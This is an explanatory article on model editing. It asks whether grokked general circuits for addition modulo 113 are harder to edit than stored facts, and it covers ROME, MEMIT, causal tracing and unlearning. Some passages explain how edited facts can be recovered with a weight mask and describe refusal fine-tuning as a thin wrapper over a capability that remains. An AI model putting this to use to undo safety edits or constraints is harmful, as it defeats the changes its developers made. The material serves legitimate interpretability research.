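# Does a shift from memorized to general circuits make model behavior harder to edit?

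## Recall, computation and four ways to change a model

Model editing means changing chosen behaviors of a trained neural network without retraining it from scratch. An editor might correct an outdated fact, replace a rule, or stop the model from answering certain questions. How well the edit works may depend on how the network produced the old behavior. A network can recall an answer it has stored individually, or compute it with a general method that also works on questions absent from the training data. Training sometimes moves a network from recall to computation on the same task. Whether edits then become harder to make or less likely to last is an open question.

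Addition modulo 113 can be done by recall or by computation. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 57 + 80 gives 137, which becomes 24. A lookup table for the task holds 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, one for each ordered pair of inputs. A program can instead use a single rule, which is to add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. Both return the same answer for every pair, so nobody could tell them apart from their answers alone.

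Whether the table or the program is harder to edit depends on the edit. Suppose 57 + 80 should now give 25. In the table, a programmer overwrites one entry and the other 12,768 stay the same. The program has no entry for 57 + 80, so the programmer has to add a special case or change the rule. A special case leaves the rule intact but adds a bit of storage that the program did not need before. Changing the rule to give 25, for instance by adding one to every sum, changes all the other answers too. But if every answer should go up by one, the program needs only one small change, while the table needs 12,769.

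Real tasks often mix recall and computation. In writing about how language models recall facts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that knowing LeBron James's team is little help in working out Donovan Mitchell's, so a model can only memorize such facts. Forming English plurals takes both recall and computation, because adding "s" works for most nouns but a model has to store "children" separately.

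### What training changes

A neural network contains no visible table and no visible program. It consists of weights, numbers that multiply and combine the input signals on their way to the output. For modular addition the output is 113 scores, one for each possible answer, which a standard formula turns into probabilities. Training then adjusts all the weights in small steps so as to lower a quantity called the loss. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use a loss with two parts, which in simplified notation is:

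$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \log p(y_i \mid x_i) \; + \; \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first part is the training loss. *D* is the number of training examples, and *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer *y* for the input *x*. A network that spread its probability evenly over the 113 answers would have a training loss of log 113, or about 4.7, while one that was always right and nearly certain would have a loss close to zero. The second part is weight decay, a penalty on the overall size of the weights *θ*, and *α* sets its strength. The penalty makes training favor the way of fitting the examples that needs smaller weights to give confident answers.

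Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a finished network, usually with a smaller and more specialized dataset. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a task, from knowledge editing, which updates particular facts with little data and computation.

A circuit is the part of a network's internal computation that produces a given behavior. A memorizing circuit stores the training examples individually, so it answers them correctly but fails on unseen inputs. A general circuit computes answers with a procedure that also works on unseen inputs. One network can contain both for the same task. Both give right answers on the training examples, so low training loss doesn't show which one the network is using. Researchers find out by testing the network on inputs they held out of training.

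### Grokking

In most training runs, accuracy on held-back inputs rises roughly in step with accuracy on the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an exception in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the blanks in operation tables. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn what a symbol meant only from the equations that contained it.

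The best-known curve from Power and colleagues comes from division modulo 97, with half of all the equations in the training set. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. Someone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorized its examples and would never generalize. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in this run, to show how late generalization can begin.

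Grokking is a jump in accuracy on unseen inputs that comes long after the network has fitted its training data. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) divide it into a memorization phase, a plateau with no apparent change, and a generalization phase. They report that its causes are still disputed and that several mechanisms may be at work at different stages.

The modulo 113 version comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It fitted the training pairs quickly, and its accuracy on the others climbed to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes through the training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a change from a memorized table of sums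 to the principle behind it.

Grokking is close to a natural experiment for studying editing. A researcher can save one copy of the network on the plateau and another after the jump, then try the same edit on both. The copies share an architecture and training data, and both answer the training pairs correctly. However, the later copy has also had far more training, and its weights may differ in size as well as arrangement. If it is harder to edit, the general circuit is therefore only one of several possible causes.

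### Four kinds of change

An *exception edit* changes the answer on one or a few inputs and keeps the rule everywhere else. An example is making 57 + 80 give 25 while every other sum stays correct. Power and colleagues describe what the network must then represent as "a simple function + k exceptions." Where there is no rule, as with which team an athlete plays for, the same operation just replaces one stored fact with another.

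A *rule edit* changes a rule and all the answers that follow from it. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of redefining the geometric mean of two numbers from √(a × b) to √(a + b). After a successful edit, the model should write the new formula, describe it correctly in words, and get 5 for the numbers 16 and 9. If it recites the new formula but still calculates with the old one, the edit has changed only how it states the rule.

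*Removal*, or unlearning, has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "unlearning" for erasing the influence of chosen training examples, so that the resulting model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained without them. Other work uses the word for removing a model's ability to give certain answers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removing data from suppressing outputs.

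The two aims nearly coincide in a memorizing circuit, where deleting the entry for 57 + 80 also removes the answer, but they diverge in a general circuit. If a new network is trained without 57 + 80 and finds the rule from the remaining pairs, it will still answer 24, so a correct deletion by the retraining standard leaves the answer in place. Removing the answer would require an exception to the rule. Yoon and colleagues raise a larger version of the problem, in which a developer must unlearn mathematical reasoning examples that it had no right to use. Stopping the model from answering the original questions is weak evidence of unlearning if those examples helped build a broader skill that the model still has. A learner that keeps only a rule can also have the opposite problem, because it may have discarded information that a later deletion needs. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove this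 for several simple learners in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*.

A *constraint* is fine-tuning meant to change when or whether a model uses a capability, without removing the capability. For example, one could train the modulo 113 network to give sums only when the input includes a permission symbol, and otherwise to output "no answer." A more familiar example is training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) uses the word "wrapper" for a minimal change that fine-tuning adds on top of a capability. A wrapper can make it look as if the capability itself has changed.

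### Four measures of success

Efficacy is whether the edited input now gets the intended answer. Spread is whether the edit carries over to rewordings and to consequences of the changed fact or rule. Locality is whether behavior that should not change stays the same. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) define similar criteria in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, called reliability, generalizability and locality. In their example of a consequence, an edit makes Keir Starmer prime minister of the UK in place of Rishi Sunak, so the model should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse.

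What counts as success on each measure depends on the kind of change:

| Change | Efficacy | Spread | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception edit: 57 + 80 gives 25 | 57 + 80 gives 25 | 80 + 57 gives 25 too | The other 12,767 pairs keep their old sums |
| Rule edit: every sum goes up by one | The pairs in the editing data give the new sums | All remaining pairs do as well | Other tasks, such as subtraction, stay the same |
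| Removal of 57 + 80 from the training data | The model treats 57 + 80 as a retrained model would | The same holds for 80 + 57 | Other sums match the retrained model's |
| Constraint: sums only with a permission symbol | No sum without the symbol | The same holds for pairs absent from the fine-tuning data | Correct sums with the symbol |

Efficacy alone is weak evidence of what an edit changed. If 57 + 80 now gives 25, the editor may have made an exception for that pair or shifted every sum by one, and only testing other pairs can distinguish the two. If the other sums have also shifted, that counts as good spread for a rule edit but as a serious failure of locality for an exception.

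Durability is whether an edit survives further training, changes to the weights, or questions that reach the answer another way. Cheng and colleagues measure one part of it with what they call the edit flip ratio, the share of initially successful edits that fail after later fine-tuning. An edit can do well on the other three measures at first and still score badly on durability.

### Two hypotheses

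One hypothesis is that the shift to general circuits makes editing harder because many answers depend on the same computation, so there is no single entry to rewrite. The grokked network for addition modulo 113 treats numbers as rotations around a circle, and it uses the same weights to compute 57 + 80 as it does for other pairs. Changing those weights to alter one sum should therefore alter many others. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) proposes a similar mechanism for facts, in which editing one fact may shatter a geometric structure that holds many related facts, damaging the others.

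Wang and colleagues suspect instead that a rule's formula, its description in words and its worked examples may rely on different computations inside the model, so an edit in one place would miss some of them. On this view, too, there is no single entry to edit, but the expected failure is different. Scattered computations should hurt spread, because the edit never reaches everything it ought to change, whereas shared computations should hurt locality, because the edit spills over.

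The rival hypothesis is that a general circuit is easier to edit than thousands of tangled memories because it is compact and orderly. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) reason that better-organized internal representations should allow more selective forgetting. But they also worry that the very long training behind grokking might entrench the training examples more deeply.

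A bolder version comes from AI safety. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, supposes that a capable AI contains a general search process that takes a goal as its input. With good enough tools for reading a network's internals, engineers could find that process and give it a goal of their choosing. Critics in the comments doubted that efficient systems would be organized so neatly. A chess engine such as Stockfish searches through moves, but its strength comes from shortcuts for judging who is winning, which would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. The essay's defenders answered that a general search could produce new shortcuts for a new goal, as people do when they take on an unfamiliar job.

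Resolving the dispute depends on where a circuit stores what someone wants to change. In the one-line program for modular addition, the number 113 appears once, so replacing it with 109 is enough to change the rule. A faster program could use many constants precomputed for 113. It would be just as general, since it would still answer all 12,769 pairs, but no single number in it would set the modulus. So a circuit can be general in the questions it answers and still be awkward to edit.

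Each hypothesis may hold for a different kind of change. Exception edits seem to best support the view that generality makes editing harder, because they require a shared computation to treat one input differently from all others. Rule edits seem to best support the opposing view, provided that the rule is controlled by something like a single setting. Which hypothesis holds for removal depends largely on whether the goal is to match a retrained model or to stop the model from giving an answer. It is less clear which hypothesis fits constraints, because they are meant to control access to the circuit without changing it. A general circuit works on inputs that the fine-tuning data never included, so the constraint has to generalize at least as widely as the capability it restrains.

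## How stored facts are edited, and how firmly the edits hold

Facts that a model can only recall are the natural comparison for judging whether general circuits are harder to edit. The edits in this section mostly replace one such fact with another, for example by changing the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. Researchers had developed the main methods by 2022, on models that are small by present standards, and later work has mostly tested how well the edits hold.

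### Feed-forward layers as memories

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to that token's vector, so information builds up from layer to layer.

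About two-thirds of a transformer's weights are in the feed-forward parts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each one works as a memory made of many pairs, with a key vector *k* and a value vector *v* in each pair:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The layer compares its input *x* with every key. The function *f* turns a poor match into zero and a good match into a positive coefficient. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its coefficient.

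Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by sampling 160 of them from a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that produced the largest coefficients, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes," and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next word matched the word that actually followed in its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

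A layer is only partly like a lookup table, because it combines many pairs to make a prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair. Even to change a recalled fact, an editor therefore has to change the combined output of many pairs, whereas a programmer can change one of the 12,769 sums in the table by overwriting a single entry.

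### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a way to find which internal vectors matter for a given fact. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and usually gets the answer wrong.
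3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried information the model needed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the fact passes through the model.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. They then restored the feed-forward and attention parts separately, over ten neighboring layers at a time. At that same token, the feed-forward parts recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.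 They hypothesized that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later moves the relevant fact to the end of the sentence.

### Writing one fact into one layer

The same paper introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix, *W*, in one of those middle layers. *W* holds all the layer's values. The term "key" is broader in ROME than in Geva and colleagues' work. A key *k* is the whole list of coefficients that a subject produces, and *Wk* is the layer's output for that subject.

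An edit needs a key for the subject and a new output for that key. ROME computes the key *k*\* by placing each of 50 short random texts before the subject's name and averaging the coefficients at the name's last token. It then searches numerically for an output *v*\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were before the edit, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

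The last step is to find a new matrix *Ŵ* that gives exactly *v*\* for *k*\* and disturbs the old memories as little as possible. If the columns of *K* are the old keys and the columns of *V* their outputs, the problem is:

$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

ROME assumes that training already made *W* the best fit to the old memories. For a least-squares fit, that means *WKKᵀ = VKᵀ*. The new constraint adds one term to this equation, with a vector *Λ* still to be found:

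$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing *C* for *KKᵀ*, leaves *(Ŵ − W)C = Λk*\**ᵀ*. Solving for *Ŵ*, and then choosing *Λ* so that the constraint holds, gives the update:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column times one row. The matrix *C* describes which directions are common among the old keys. Nobody can read the old keys out of a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from the keys that Wikipedia text produces. Under the formula, the edit also shifts the output for any other key *k* by *Λ* times the overlap between *k* and *C*⁻¹*k*\*, so a subject whose key has no overlap keeps its old output exactly.

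Suppose a toy layer has keys made of two numbers and outputs that are scores for Seattle and Paris. Nine of the ten old keys are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1), so *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The old matrix gives (4, 0) for the common key and (6, 0) for the rare one, so it places all ten subjects in Seattle. For the Space Needle's key, (1, 1), the old matrix gives (10, 0), and the edit should change that output to (0, 10).

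The output has to change by (−10, 10). *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (1/9, 1), and its product with *k*\* is 10/9, so *Λ* is (−9, 9). The new matrix is:

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -9 \\ 9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{9} & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 1 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle now gives (0, 10), as intended. The nine common subjects give (3, 1) and stay in Seattle, but the rare one gives (−3, 9) and moves to Paris by accident. Without the weighting by *C*, the nine common subjects would also have moved, giving (−1, 5). ROME concentrates the damage in directions that few old memories use. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so its subjects can overlap far less than they do here.

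Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. One statement changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After that edit, GPT-2 XL continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie" by crediting him with the first vaccine, but it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. The edit had affected more than one sentence about Curie and had not spread to Millikan. However, ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

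### Thousands of facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to large batches. MEMIT puts all the new keys into one matrix *K*₁ and computes a single update:

$$\Delta = R K_1^T \,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

*R* holds the gaps between the desired outputs and the current ones, and *C*₀ serves the same purpose as *C*, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect old memories. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference in objective is that ROME forces the new fact to hold exactly, while MEMIT balances new facts against old ones. With the same *C*, MEMIT's version of the toy edit would move the Space Needle only to about (4.7, 5.3), so Paris would barely win.

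MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It works upward, and at each layer it divides the remaining change equally among the layers left to edit. Layer 3 therefore supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on.

The scores below are for GPT-J on CounterFact. For edited facts and rewordings, the score is how often the new answer is more probable than the true one. For similar subjects, it is how often the true answer is still more probable.

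| Method | Edited facts | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, one fact | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME, one fact | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| ROME, 10,000 facts in turn | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 facts in one batch | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning always makes the model give the new answer for the edited subject, but the model then gives that answer for nearly everyone else too. ROME avoids this when editing one fact, and MEMIT largely avoids it when editing 10,000. ROME performed well for up to about 10 edits in a row and began to degrade at 32.

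Real updates arrive over time, and making edits one after another is harder than making them all at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. As edits accumulated, the scores for similar subjects fell steadily and earlier edits began to fail, although ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT.

The problem remains on newer models. In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) tested streams of 839 to 1,301 edits. On two Llama models, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their efficacy on CounterFact. On Qwen3-8B, ROME kept an efficacy of about 0.98, but its locality was 0.20 or lower. Li and colleagues counted only exact matches, which is stricter than comparing two probabilities, so their scores will look worse than those in the table even for equally good edits. Their own method gives each edit a learned gate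 that opens only for matching inputs. It kept efficacy at 0.955 or higher and locality at 0.981 or higher in every test, but only 22% to 47% of rewordings got the new answer. In a sample of CounterFact edits on one model, the gates opened to an average of 0.86 for the original request and 0.057 for rewordings. Editing many facts therefore still requires trading spread against locality, even when the facts follow from no rule.

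### Editing somewhere else works too

ROME's success looked like evidence that causal tracing had found where the model stores its facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME edits a fact more successfully at the layers where causal tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

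Knowing where tracing found a fact barely helped predict where editing it would succeed. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's usual layer and close to zero in most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised that to 94.8%. These results count against the view that editing replaces a stored entry, because edits should then work best where tracing found the fact.

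ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored rewordings and similar subjects, and again with a second model, a second dataset and another way of locating facts. They also tried other tasks, including erasing a fact, where knowing its location ought to help. Tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

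Their explanation is that an edit can override information from other layers because every layer adds to the same running vector. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the old answer was stored at the edited location. The explanation also doesn't require the old answer to have been stored at all, so an addition strong enough to override a recalled answer might also override one computed by a general circuit, as long as the addition appears only for the intended input.

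### Side effects and reversions

Researchers usually test locality by asking about other subjects, such as the Louvre after an edit to the Eiffel Tower. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, asked about other properties of the same subject. On GPT-J, a ROME edit lowered the usual locality score only from 82.4% to 79.5%, but accuracy on unrelated facts about the edited subject fell from 79.7% to 11.9%. MEMIT did only a little better, at 17.4%. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model may give the tower's color as "New York."

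The cause seems to lie in attention. After the edit, some attention heads, the units that make up each attention part, put far too much weight on the edited subject and carry the new answer into sentences where it doesn't belong. When the researchers restored the original attention patterns in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one test and by 90% on another. Penalizing shifts in attention during editing also reduced the damage substantially, and the edits remained almost as effective. So the damage may be more a flaw of these editing methods than an unavoidable result of changing a stored fact.

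Old answers can also return after an edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but goes back to the old one in certain contexts. They put one of three kinds of text before the prompt: an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated many times, or a question containing it. One edit changed the model's answer for Tim Cook's employer from Apple to the BBC. The test prompt repeated the word "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by."

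On Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 100% on the plain prompts, but the model returned to the old answer in 55% of the tests with a summary, 62% with repetition and 38% with a question. AlphaEdit, a newer method, also scored 100% on the plain prompts, but the model returned to the old answer in 73% of the summary tests. Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or a third method, MEND, so these are failure rates on prompts chosen for being difficult, not general failure rates.

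Xie and colleagues traced the reversions to particular attention heads in later layers. After ROME edits, switching off the most prominent of these heads cut the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36%, but raised that of the new answer only from 16% to 21%. They conclude that those heads hold the original knowledge. However, all three kinds of added text contain or strongly suggest the old answer, so part of the effect might come from heads copying an answer such as "Apple" from the prompt rather than recalling it from the weights.

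### Is the old fact still there?

*One Mask to Rule Them All*, by Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), avoids that ambiguity by changing the weights and leaving the prompt alone. The researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 edits. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros that switches off selected weights in the edited matrix. They trained it to restore the original answers while removing only a small share of the weights and otherwise keeping the model's behavior close to the original. They then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training, drawn from the same ten types of fact.

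In GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10% of the edited layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer in 82% of the unseen ROME edits, up from 0.2% without the mask. Across both editing methods and three models, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. The mask's training did not include these answers, so the model must still have contained them.

This follows partly from ROME's formula, which adds a matrix to *W*. Anyone who knows the added matrix can subtract it and recover the original model exactly. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the matrix's rank-one structure to identify the edited layer. With the mask, an attacker or auditor doesn't need to know the edit, because many unrelated edits depend on the same weights.

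Holmov and colleagues argue that the edits suppress the old fact by capturing attention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was 35 times its normal size, and attention in later layers responded strongly to it. The later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. The mask removed most of the extra attention. When the researchers kept the mask on while ROME made new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. That is still too high to support their claim that the shared mechanism is necessary, since some edits evidently worked another way.

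Suppression would also help explain why edited models often fail on two-step questions that depend on the new fact. The result applies to ROME and MEMIT, and Holmov and colleagues did not test methods that work differently. It also concerns people who can alter the weights, since a user who only types questions can't apply a mask.

### Aiming at the lookup itself

If edits fail because they suppress a fact downstream of its source, changing the source should work better. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing which parts of a model to train when editing or removing facts. One selects components mainly by their effect on the model's output, so it can include parts that only pass an answer along. The other selects components involved in the lookup, where the model first retrieves information about the subject.

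In tests of several models on a set of sports facts and on CounterFact, edits to the lookup components held up better when researchers asked for the fact in a different format. The edits also resisted attempts to reteach the unwanted information and had fewer side effects. Some of them disrupted the model's hidden knowledge of the old fact more than any other method tested.

This seems to contradict Hase and colleagues, who found that a fact's location hardly mattered, but the two studies located facts differently and tested different things. Hase and colleagues checked whether the new answer appeared right after the edit, while Guo and colleagues checked whether the change survived other formats and retraining. An edit in the wrong place can change the answer at first but leave the old one intact, so that a later prompt or a little training brings it back. Location may therefore matter much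 more for how well an edit holds up than for whether it works at first.

A single edit to a recalled fact reliably produces the new answer and usually carries over to rewordings, but the standard methods leave the old answer recoverable. So if the old sum for 57 + 80 comes back after an exception edit, the general circuit is not necessarily to blame, because stored facts can come back too. Showing that general circuits resist editing requires evidence that the same kind of edit fails more often, or does more damage, when the model computes the old answer instead of recalling it. The work of Guo and colleagues suggests one reason this might happen. An editor can try to damage the lookup for one stored fact, but a shared computation may offer no such target.

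## How a general circuit computes, and what changing it does

Researchers know almost completely how the network that adds modulo 113 works, so it is a good case for checking whether a shared computation contains anything an editor can target. Nanda and colleagues reconstructed its procedure from the trained weights. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down exact weights that solve the same task in a simpler network. With these formulas, one can predict the effects of many edits before trying them.

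### Adding by rotation

On a clock face with *p* positions instead of twelve, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*a*/*p*, and adding *b* turns the hand further by 2π*b*/*p*. A full turn brings the hand back to the same position, so it ends at the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by *p*. The network uses several such clocks at once. On the clock with frequency *k*, adding one turns the hand by *k* positions, so *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*.

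The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which trace waves as *a* increases. To add two angles *x* and *y*, it relies on the standard identities:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

It then compares the sum with every possible answer *c*. Leaving aside how strongly each frequency counts, the score for *c* is:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

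Every cosine in this sum equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2, the scores are:

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| *k* = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
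| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The three waves all peak at 2 and largely cancel everywhere else.

Modulo 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, but the main network Nanda and colleagues studied uses only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency alone would put the right answer ahead by a very thin margin. For 57 + 80, frequency 14 gives the right answer, 24, a score of 1 and gives both 16 and 32 a score of 0.998. Frequency 35 gives those two rivals −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 24 scores 5 and the rivals about 1.4 each. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a modulus *p*, roughly log *p* frequencies can keep the right answer ahead by a fixed gap, so a larger modulus needs few extra frequencies.

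### Weights that produce the waves

Gromov's network has a single hidden layer, and each of its neurons squares its input. Take a neuron with frequency *k*, and write *θ* for 2π*k*/*p*. Its weights are:

- cos(*θa* + *φ*) from the first number, *a*
- cos(*θb* + *ψ*) from the second number, *b*
- cos(*θc* + *φ* + *ψ*) to the score for each answer, *c*

The phases *φ* and *ψ* shift the waves sideways. They can differ at random from neuron to neuron, as long as the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. Squaring supplies the products that the identities call for:

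$$\begin{aligned}\left(\cos(\theta a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta b+\psi)\right)^2 = 1 &+ \tfrac12\cos(2\theta a+2\varphi)+\tfrac12\cos(2\theta b+2\psi)\\ &+\cos(\theta(a+b)+\varphi+\psi)+\cos(\theta(a-b)+\varphi-\psi)\end{aligned}$$

Only the term with *a* + *b* is useful. Multiplying it by the output weight gives ½cos(*θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), in which the phases cancel, plus an unwanted wave. That wave and the other unwanted terms all keep some phase, so they average out toward zero when many neurons with different phases add their outputs, while the useful parts reinforce one another. A wider network is more accurate because it has more copies of each frequency. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula with random phases, because training can tune the phases to cancel more exactly.

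Neurons in most networks apply ReLU instead of squaring their input. ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters by training a ReLU network on addition modulo 23 and then replacing ReLU without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they substituted squaring or absolute values, but fell to about 4%, which is chance, when they substituted cubing or left the input unchanged. The trained weights evidently suit Gromov's scheme even though the network learned them with ReLU.

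### Evidence from trained networks

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by splitting the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs into frequencies, removing some, and measuring the loss on what was left. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the other frequencies were mostly noise. In another test, they removed the ten directions through which the hidden layer passes cosines and sines of the key frequencies to the output. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 of a network that gives every answer equal probability. Networks from four more training runs used different key frequencies, three or four in each, but showed the same pattern.

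The same deletions can track the circuit as it forms. *Restricted loss* is the loss with only the key frequencies kept. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed, so it rises when the network starts to need the waves even for pairs it has memorized. These progress measures divide the main run into three periods:

1. Up to about 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorizes. Excluded loss falls along with training loss.
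2. From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. The network is building the general circuit, but its loss on unseen pairs hardly moves.
3. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, weight decay clears away the memorized answers. Only now does accuracy on unseen pairs jump.

A copy of the network saved at 9,000 passes still fails on unseen pairs, yet it already contains most of the general circuit. This complicates any experiment that edits one copy from the plateau and another from after the jump. A fair "before" copy would have to come from around pass 1,400.

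Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found a similar delay in 20 small networks trained on addition modulo 31. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. They also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden neurons, using only the training pairs. That layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output did. A network can therefore have a usable general computation in its hidden layer while its answers still look memorized.
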